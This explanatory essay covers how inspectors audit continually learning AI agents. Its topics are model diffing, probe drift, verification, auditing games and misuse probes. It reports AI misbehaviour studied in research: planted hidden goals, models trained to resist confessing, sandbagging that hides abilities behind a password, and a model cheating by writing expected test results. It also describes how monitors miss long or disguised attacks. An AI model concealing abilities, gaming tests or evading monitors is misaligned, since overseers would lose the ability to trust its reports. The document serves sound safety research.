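Some experimental models change their own weights while they work, which researchers call test-time training. Samuel Knoche's essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains two designs from Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network M, whose weights W change as the model reads. For each key k and value v, the model measures how badly the memory recalls the pair and adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

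error = |M(k) − v|²

u′ = m × u − η × (gradient of the error)

W′ = (1 − d) × W + u′

Here u carries over part of the previous adjustments, m sets how much of them to keep, η is the step size and d is the rate of forgetting. A surprising input causes a large error and therefore a large change to M. If M is a single matrix and there is no momentum, this is essentially the Gated DeltaNet update. Whether M is called a recurrent state or a weight is therefore partly a matter of naming, and an inspector mainly needs to know whether the change outlasts the session.

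The other design, Hope, divides much of the network into blocks that update at different rates, and almost all its weights can change during use. The largest Titans model that Knoche reported had 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. If every user's copy has different weights, a company can no longer process many users' requests together on one shared model, which makes the service more expensive.

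### Comparing activations before and after an update

An inspector can run the old and new versions of a model on the same text and study how their activations differ. This is called model diffing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a simple form of it:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

The researchers took this average over 10,000 ordinary texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer. They converted δ into words and also used it as a steering vector. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only lists of numbers. Its δ produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the texts were unrelated to its training.

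The tests covered 33 models with up to 32 billion parameters. An auditing agent that could use the method's results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. The method should therefore work better on an agent that learns from one repetitive job than on an assistant that learns from varied work.

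A crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that receives both models' activations at once, can give a more detailed comparison by learning which features the models share and which belong to only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different designs, such as Llama and Qwen, and uses steering to check relevant features. This could help when a developer replaces an agent's underlying model, but each comparison took 100 million pairs of activations, which is impractical after every small update. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that for finding backdoors it may be better to train on the differences between the two models' activations, since the inspector is looking for what changed.

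Inspectors should compare each new version of an agent with the version they last audited, as well as with the previous day's, because a hundred daily changes that each look negligible can together change the agent substantially.

### When an audit expires

An audit describes the version of an agent that the auditor tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. The original report on its refusals becomes wrong even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

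Probes expire too. Suppose the warehouse agent updates its weights every night, and a probe for the door was 94% accurate at release. Every four weeks, the inspector makes a copy of the agent, switches off its learning and tests the original probe on 200 new runs in which a coin toss sets the door. Switching off learning matters because the agent could otherwise learn from the test. These are invented results:

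| Weeks after release | Original probe correct | Newly fitted probe correct | Agent turns the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | – | 191 |
| 4 | 184 | – | 190 |
| 8 | 175 | 187 | 192 |
| 12 | 139 | 186 | 190 |

At 94% accuracy, the probe should get about 188 of the 200 runs right, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 3.4. The inspector decides in advance to investigate if fewer than 178 are right, which is more than three standard deviations below the expected number. A probe that had not deteriorated would trigger this rule about once in 450 checks. The rule would catch a fall to 85% about nine times in ten, but a fall to 90% only about a quarter of the time, so detecting small declines reliably takes more runs.

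The alarm goes off at week 8. The newly fitted probe still works, so the information has only moved to a different direction, a change that did not show in the agent's behaviour. Without the check, the original probe would have stayed in use, and by week 12 it would have misreported the door's state about 30% of the time.

The inspector should then repeat the interventions with the new probe. They should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, say every three months, even if the alarm hasn't gone off, because a probe can still read information accurately after the agent has stopped using it.

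Checking internal mechanisms could take less work than repeating every behavioural test. The Oxford essay gives the hypothetical example of monitoring 50 features that implement refusal instead of trying countless prompts, but notes that researchers lack mature methods for tracking features through updates.

### Testing where learning might lead

Periodic checks find a problem only after it has appeared. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study an agent's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change with experience. Before release, evaluators would run copies of the agent through many simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause learning at intervals to test each copy. They would also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how an agent will change during use.

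This requires far more testing. An evaluation of 1,000 tests grows to 240,000 if it is repeated at 12 pauses in each of 20 histories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that evaluators would struggle to fake the months of connected events that build up in a real agent's memory.

Forecasts may also fail for the more basic reason that small differences between agents can grow quickly. If a difference of 1% doubles with every week of learning, it reaches 64% in six weeks. Agents may also settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of diverging histories is enough to reveal sensitivity to small differences, but no number of histories that stay close together can rule it out.

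### Gating updates and rolling them back

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by holding back each update until it passes a set of tests, and restoring an earlier version if something goes wrong. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* finds no strong reason why withholding updates until a monitor approves the agent's output would make the agent much less capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend gating and rolling back updates to keep an agent within the range where forecasts work.

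*MemGuard* (2026) puts a gate on memories too, giving new ones a provisional status and verifying them repeatedly before the agent can rely on them. It warns that the verifier can accept a bad memory or reject a useful one, and recommends human review and rollback when the stakes are high.

Gating is the better starting point for most agents because it turns continuous change into a series of fixed versions that existing methods can handle. But a gate stops only what its tests detect, and a slow drift can pass one update at a time. Simulated histories can show which kinds of drift the gate would miss. Rollback also has to cover every level at which the agent learns. If the warehouse agent goes back to last month's weights but keeps the notes it has written since, it may learn the same bad habit again from those notes.

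## Proving properties of learned agents and building agents whose models can be checked

Unlike the tests used to decide whether to accept an update, a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to try. But it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that the warehouse agent never turns left after seeing the door closed does not show that the agent won't drop its box.

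*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT as an example of what testing can miss. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof covers both test inputs and real ones, so a model can't evade it by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

### Interval bounds

Suppose the part of the warehouse agent that chooses its turn takes in two numbers from the internal state, x₁ and x₂. Whenever the agent last saw the door closed, both lie between 0 and 4. The network has two units and one output, and the agent turns right if y is positive:

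h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 3

The inspector wants to prove that y is positive for every pair of inputs in this range. Interval arithmetic does this by working out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −4 | 4 |
| h₁ | 0 | 8 |
| h₂ | 0 | 4 |
| y | −1 | 11 |

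Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 4 + 3 = −1. So y never goes below −1, but this doesn't prove that the agent always turns right.

In fact, y never goes below 3. For y to reach −1, h₁ would have to be 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and h₂ would have to be 4, which requires x₁ = 4. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though both units receive the same inputs. In a deep network, each layer adds to this overestimate, and the final range can become too wide to be useful.

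### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the input range and repeating the calculation on each part:

| Part | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 9 |
| x₁ from 2 to 4 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 11 |

Both lower bounds are positive, so the proof is finished. If one part had still allowed negative values, the verifier would have split only that part again. The verifier also searches for inputs that break the property, and a single such input disproves it. If time runs out before the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is "unknown".

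The verifier can do better still by keeping formulas instead of ranges and treating the cases where a unit is active and inactive separately. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂, so y simplifies to 2x₂ + 3. Otherwise, h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂ + 3. Neither formula can go below 3, so checking these two cases gives the exact minimum.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This can take too long, because each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and verifiers finish only because good bounds let them discard most combinations in large groups.

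### Proofs about an agent in a loop

The proof about y covers a single decision. The agent also has to keep x₁ and x₂ in the right range from when it sees the closed door until it reaches the junction, which may take dozens of steps.

Applying interval bounds step by step can give a range far wider than the true one. Suppose a robot driving along an aisle halves its offset d from the middle at every step by making a correction u = −0.5d. If d starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But interval arithmetic treats d and u as unrelated, so after one step it gives d + u a range of −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten.

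Proving that the state never leaves a chosen set avoids this growth. Suppose that while the door is out of sight, the agent updates both x₁ and x₂ by the rule

x′ = 0.5x + 1 + n

where n stands for the effect of the current observation and everything else in the state, and lies between −1 and 1. If x is between 0 and 4, then x′ is at least 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Values that start in the range therefore stay in it. The full proof needs three facts:

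1. When the agent sees the door closed, x₁ and x₂ enter the range from 0 to 4.
2. While the door is out of sight, no observation can move them out of it.
3. At the junction, any values in the range make y positive.

Each fact concerns one step, but together they cover every history of any length, so the verifier doesn't have to check each of the 10⁴⁰ possible histories of 40 steps. The difficulty is finding a set large enough that the state never leaves it and small enough that every state in it leads to the right action.

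### What current verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the latest annual competition, reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks:

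| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | 100% |

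When researchers first posed the aircraft problems, some took days to solve and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The network with 138 million parameters classifies images rather than controlling an agent, and the properties to be verified concern changes to the pixels of particular pictures. The two benchmarks closest to a working agent cover many more situations but use tiny networks. For the safety certificates, the verifier has to show that the property holds everywhere in a bounded state space, and that a safe state always leads to another safe state. These states have only two to six dimensions, compared with 3,072 in the memory of the blind navigation agents. The controller also receives the full state, so it doesn't have to remember anything, such as a door.

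Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together. The benchmark's networks are narrow and have only two or three layers, yet the winning tool still left more than a third of the problems unsolved. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. That result needs checking because the designers had removed almost every problem with a counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly certified everything could go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

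Verifiers themselves have bugs. The organisers marked 94 of the fourth-placed tool's results, and one of the winner's, as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. They hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the real network rounds at every operation. The second-placed tool, which had no incorrect results, was built in two months with Claude Code, so AI is already making verifiers easier to write.

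The language benchmark shows how narrow a proven property can be. A language model turns sentences into vectors, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the vectors to sort the sentences, for example by whether they ask if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks every vector in a box drawn around rephrasings of one sentence. It doesn't check the language model, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. Even so, the property was false in 662 of 1,080 cases.

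### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier that doesn't use an understanding of how a network works may have to check a huge number of cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce that number by first working out how the network does its task.

The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all worked in much the same way. Each network attends mostly to the largest number, giving it about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to.

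Each of their proofs has two parts. A program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's answer is a valid bound for any network of this design. The program can use the explanation to skip cases, but for everything the explanation leaves out, it has to assume the worst. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs:

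| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using some understanding of the network made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Relying on the explanation to shorten the proof further lowered the proven accuracy much more, because the explanation was only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, although the relationship was moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

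*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. This standard is stricter than most interventions can offer, because a proof has to account for every input, whereas an explanation that works on average can pass a patching experiment.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless error. Suppose 100 components each differ from the explanation by 0.1, in directions that look random. The differences mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 1. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all point the same way and total 10. In their experiment, approximating several matrices separately produced a worst-case error orders of magnitude above the true one, which made the bound useless. The researchers suspect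 that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the method may never scale to large models unless researchers replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

The warehouse proof relied on the same idea. The inspector knew that x₁ and x₂ carried the door's state and replaced the rest of the network with n. If n could reach 2 instead of 1, x₁ could leave its range and the proof would fail, even if that never happened in practice.

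### World models written as code

Instead of explaining a network after training, developers can build an agent whose world model is already readable. Upreti and colleagues argue that storing the world model outside the network gives developers a specific object to inspect. For the warehouse door, it could be a short function that returns the probability that the door is open:

```
def update_door(p_open, seen):
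    if seen == "open":
        return 1.0
    if seen == "closed":
        return 0.0
    return p_open
```

The last line keeps the old probability whenever the door is out of sight. The agent starts with p_open at 0 and turns left at the junction only if p_open is above 0.5.

In one run, the agent sees the open door at step 5, a worker shuts it at step 20, and the agent turns left at step 40 and finds it closed. The model had given this outcome a probability of zero, so the run is a counterexample. It shows that the last line is wrong, but not what should replace it. Suppose the warehouse's records show that workers shut an open door about once in 100 steps. The repair is then

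```
    return 0.99 * p_open
```

At step 40, 35 steps after the agent saw the door, the probability that the door is still open is 0.99³⁵, or about 0.70. The agent still turns left, but its model now includes the possibility that the door is closed.

The inspector can prove two things about the repaired code with a line of algebra each. Zero times 0.99 is zero, so an agent that last saw the door closed never turns left, however long ago that was. Since 0.99⁶⁸ is just above 0.5 and 0.99⁶⁹ is just below, the agent turns left only if it saw the door open within the last 68 steps. Reading the code also reveals a remaining error. In its model, a closed door never reopens, so the agent will sometimes take the long route unnecessarily.

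*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates this cycle of counterexample and repair. Its agent plays Atari-style games using weighted rules. Each rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. An inspector can therefore see, without intervening on the agent, which rules produced a move. A separate set of rules, the mechanism memory, predicts what each action will do to objects, points and lives.

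A language model proposes changes to the rules but doesn't play the game. To look for errors, the system saves the game at some point and runs the same actions in the real game and the rule-based model. It also gives the agent questions about the game to answer from its rules. Changes are judged on four measures: the game score, the answers, predictions of recorded action sequences, and predictions of new ones. The system normally accepts a change only if the change improves at least one measure and doesn't make any of the others much worse.

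The table compares this agent with one that accepts rule changes based only on score and with one trained by PPO, a standard method for training a neural network using rewards. The last two columns show how much of its original score each agent reached after the researchers changed the game, for example by making bombs faster, and let it continue learning.

| Game | PPO score | Rules, score only | Rules, full method | Predictions of new action sequences (0 to 1) | PPO after change | Full method after change |
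|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 3,800 | 96,800 | 104,010 | 0.61 | 66% | 94% |
| Seaquest | 524 | 8,442 | 11,716 | 0.55 | 60% | 90% |
| King Kong | 1,250 | 1,426 | 2,726 | 0.38 | 53% | 86% |

Most of the advantage over PPO in Kangaroo and Seaquest came from using rules at all. The additional checks helped in every game, though scores varied widely between runs in two of them. The full method also kept more of its score right after the change, so only part of its lead in the last column came from faster relearning.

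The prediction scores were well above those of a decision tree (0.14–0.21), but even the best-scoring agent's world model got many consequences wrong. Readable rules make errors easier to find, but the errors can still be common. Babayev, Sinitsa and colleagues (2026), in *SerenAI*, report a similar gap in a language model trained to predict changes of state in a fixed format: 84% of its outputs fitted the format, but only 42% exactly matched the right next state.

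The approach also depends on turning the screen into a reliable list of objects, and the rules can express only what their vocabulary covers. Shindo and colleagues expect robots and open-ended environments to need much richer descriptions.

### Learned models with a measured error

Some environments are too complicated to describe by hand. For these, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn a simplified model small enough for a verifier to analyse, and continuously measure how far the model departs from reality, called the abstraction error.

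A standard bound shows why it matters. If the model and the real environment never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event at the next step, then over T steps

|P_real − P_model| ≤ T × ε

for the probability of any event, such as a collision. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a collision within 40 steps is below 0.1% in the model. If ε is 0.001, the real chance could still be as high as 4.1%. To guarantee that it stays below 0.2%, ε would have to be no more than 0.000025.

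The error also varies from place to place. In Delgrange's example, a delivery agent trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the agent has more data. Existing estimates of abstraction error are unreliable here because they usually depend on the agent visiting the same situations as before, and improving the policy changes where the agent goes.

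Delgrange suggests keeping every model that fits the data so far and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. For unforeseen situations, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program, a verifier would look for violations of the specification, and the language model would revise the program. The paper is a research proposal and does not test the full approach. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that small errors in the model or the specification may grow as the loop repeats.

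### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these ideas into a programme they call guaranteed safe AI. Its "world model" is the description of the environment that the verifier uses, and this description doesn't have to be inside the agent.

| Component | What it does | Warehouse example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain | The floor plan, and a chance of 0–2% per step that a worker shuts the door |
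| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The agent hits a closed door on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips |
| Verifier | Produces a proof or a bound that others can check | A program that calculates the highest chance of hitting the door that the world model allows |

The rate is given as a range, 0–2%, because nobody knows its exact value. The verifier has to assume the worst case, 2%, so 35 steps after the agent saw the door open, the probability that it is still open could be as low as 0.98³⁵, or 49%. An agent that relies on its memory and drives through fails the specification, but one that stops and looks first could pass if the world model also covers how well its camera works.

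The programme allows weaker results than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison suggests that theory helps, but engineers can measure the strength of steel far more easily than anyone can predict how people will respond to an AI agent.

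### Objections and replies

**Nobody can prove that the world model matches the world.** A guarantee can fail because the model left something out, even if every step of the proof is correct. In the verification competition's drone benchmark, for example, a small neural network stands in for the drone's real physics, so the proof applies only to that approximation. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through updates.

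Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should err on the side of caution by including more possibilities than can really occur. Operators can also compare its predictions with events and stop the agent when something happens that the model ruled out. This is a good answer for a fenced-off warehouse, where few facts are relevant, but a much weaker one where people adapt to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would undermine a safety estimate based on earlier behaviour.

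**Many important properties are hard to specify.** "The agent never enters a closed doorway" is precise, but an agent that never moves also satisfies it. Adding "and delivers the box within 100 steps" fixes that. No similar addition fixes "The agent never causes harm", which requires formal definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues point to theoretical proposals for both, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting. Defining harm by setting seems more practical today. It would give useful guarantees for machinery, medical devices or access to a payment system, but would leave open what to require of a general assistant.

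**Agents built for verification may perform worse.** Developers can train image classifiers so that verifiers can prove more about them, but the competition report shows that this can reduce accuracy. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the report's test images correctly. One network trained for verification classified 83.5% correctly, and only 66.0% were proven to stay correctly classified under small changes to the pixels. When the permitted changes were four times as large, the figures for a network trained to resist them were 57.2% and 35.5%. The rule-based game agents, by contrast, outscored the neural network they were compared with, but their games were well suited to being described in terms of objects and rules.

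Developers can also leave the agent as it is and verify a shield, a small program that can block its actions. In the warehouse, the shield would block a left turn whenever p_open is 0.5 or less. Only the shield needs a proof, so the agent could be a network of any kind or size. But a shield protects only against harms that its own model can predict from the next action, and Delgrange notes that existing methods either need an accurate model of those dangers in advance or don't scale to large environments. A shield at the door wouldn't stop agent B, which takes the box to the charging point without breaking the rule.

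## Judging how far an inspection result can be trusted

Most people who rely on an inspection will not have done it themselves. Suppose the warehouse manager receives an inspector's report with two findings: the agent remembers whether the door was open, and it has no hidden goal. The manager can't rerun the tests but can ask the inspector six questions, in this order:

| Question | What a good answer contains |
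|---|---|
| Has the tool worked where the truth was known? | Hits on models with a planted trait and false alarms on harmless ones, from inspectors who didn't know which was which |
| Could another explanation fit as well? | The kind of mapping the inspector allowed, its score on an untrained network, and a test that separates the rival explanations |
| Does the result hold on new data? | Separate error rates for each kind of situation the agent will meet, and the version of the agent tested |
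| How many alarms will be false? | The false-alarm rate on ordinary cases, and an estimate of how rare the real ones are |
| Could training have shaped what the tool sees? | A list of the detectors that influenced training, and results from at least one that did not |
| Can outsiders check? | What outsiders could run, what the developer withheld, and which conclusions depend on it |

### Testing the tool where the truth is known

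In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden trait and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training, either weaker or stronger, made the models less likely to admit to their behaviour.

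The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a hit if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
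| A second model sets up many prompts in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average hit rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models given the stronger training. Averaged over all tools, the hit rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A good score on one kind of planted model therefore doesn't carry over even to another kind of planted model.

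Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. The agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. No white-box tool helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

The investigating agent sometimes reached the wrong answer even when its tool gave it the right evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A report should therefore include how well the investigator and tool performed together, since a tool that works in isolation may not help its user. It should also state whether the tool had an advantage it would lack in a real case, as the natural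 language autoencoder did when its own weights contained the planted documents.

AuditBench measures hits but not false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this, and nine wrong guesses cost it nothing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI in which a red team prepared three harmless models and two that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. The sandbagging models did badly on some tests unless their input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms.

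A blue team that didn't know which models were sandbagging had 160 person-hours to investigate them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each harmless model, and give readable evidence for its accusations.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half correct on average. In the first phase, the team suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, was fit to deploy. One of the harmless models was made by adding layers that did nothing to a copy of the weak model the team used as a trusted reference. The team put the probability that this padded copy was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected a model of that size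 to do better.

The researchers studied ten methods, three of them only after the game, when they knew the answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and raised many false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Sometimes helped harmless models more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable, and varied between harmless models |
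| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar on many tests, but reacted to harmless habits |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as the deception probes |
| Adding noise to activations (after the game) | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Some suspicious features, but perhaps not enough to avoid false alarms |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but also improved some harmless models |
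| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not on selective sandbagging |
| Training the model not to refuse | Brought no improvement in the sandbaggers |

The deception probes were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on their results. The team had tested the probes by telling models to underperform and checking that the probe scores rose. This test exposed a faulty probe on the other sandbagger, but it did not convince the team that the working probes had detected deception rather than something else. A tool needs a record on known cases partly so that people will trust its correct results.

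The game included too few models to estimate a detection rate reliably. Even if the five models were a random sample, one correct answer out of five would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 72%. Taylor and colleagues also warn that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to restore than one that a model hides for reasons of its own.

### Whether another explanation fits as well

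The manager's report includes an explanation: the agent stores the door's state and uses it to choose a turn. To test such a claim, an inspector can treat the explanation as a small algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. A mapping φ turns the activations h into new coordinates, some of which the inspector assigns to the door. The inspector takes the door's coordinates from a second run, h₂, puts them into the first and converts the result back:

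h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(h₂)))

The score is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts. The inspector trains φ to maximize this score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on φ, this test is empty. Any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

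1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. Every layer can still lead to any output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough mapping φ can recover that input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and, after the swap, pick activations that lead to the required answer. The inspector then credits the network with a computation that φ performed.

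In practice, an algorithm can be matched to a network that can't do the task. In one experiment, language models read sentences in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested learned to do this. With a flexible mapping, the researchers matched the same algorithm to all four sizes, and the match was perfect for untrained models with random weights. These scores came from sentences that the mapping had not seen in training, so holding back test data does not solve the problem.

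Restricting φ to linear mappings largely prevents an untrained network from passing the test. A linear mapping can rotate the activations but can't compute much by itself, and in the largest model its score rose only as the model learned the task. This restriction assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A low linear score therefore doesn't refute an explanation, although a high one supports it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow beyond linear mappings.

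Even a linear match may not be unique. At the junction, the value that the inspector calls "door open" could equally mean "turn left", since the two always go together. To tell which it means, the inspector can put a pallet in plain view across the left turn and transplant the value from an open-door run. The agent should drive at the pallet if the value means "turn left", but still turn right if it means "door open".

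### Probes in production

The controls for a probe described earlier can show that it works on the data the inspector collected. Real use brings other data. Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how the first designs failed. They tested on prompts that differed in kind from most of the training data, including some with hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. All figures are percentages:

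| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
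| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| The probe the team selected | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give most weight. The probe missed about one attack in ten on short prompts but nearly nine in ten on long prompts, so testing it only on short prompts would have been misleading.

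Averaging shows how this can happen. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off above zero. The average is about 2.7 in a prompt of 300 tokens, but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000. Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but in a long text some harmless tokens will score highly by chance, which explains the 44% false alarms. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It did well on long prompts without being trained on any, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training cost. It still missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them.

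An error rate also depends on who or what decided which cases were harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes whose labels come from a language model, and leaves unlabelled passages out of the evaluation. The results therefore measure agreement with that model on the passages it labelled. It is not yet known whether the probes would transfer to other deployed systems. If an agent keeps learning, even a result obtained on that same agent goes out of date as it changes.

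### Base rates

A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and the detector flags 99% of bad cases and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
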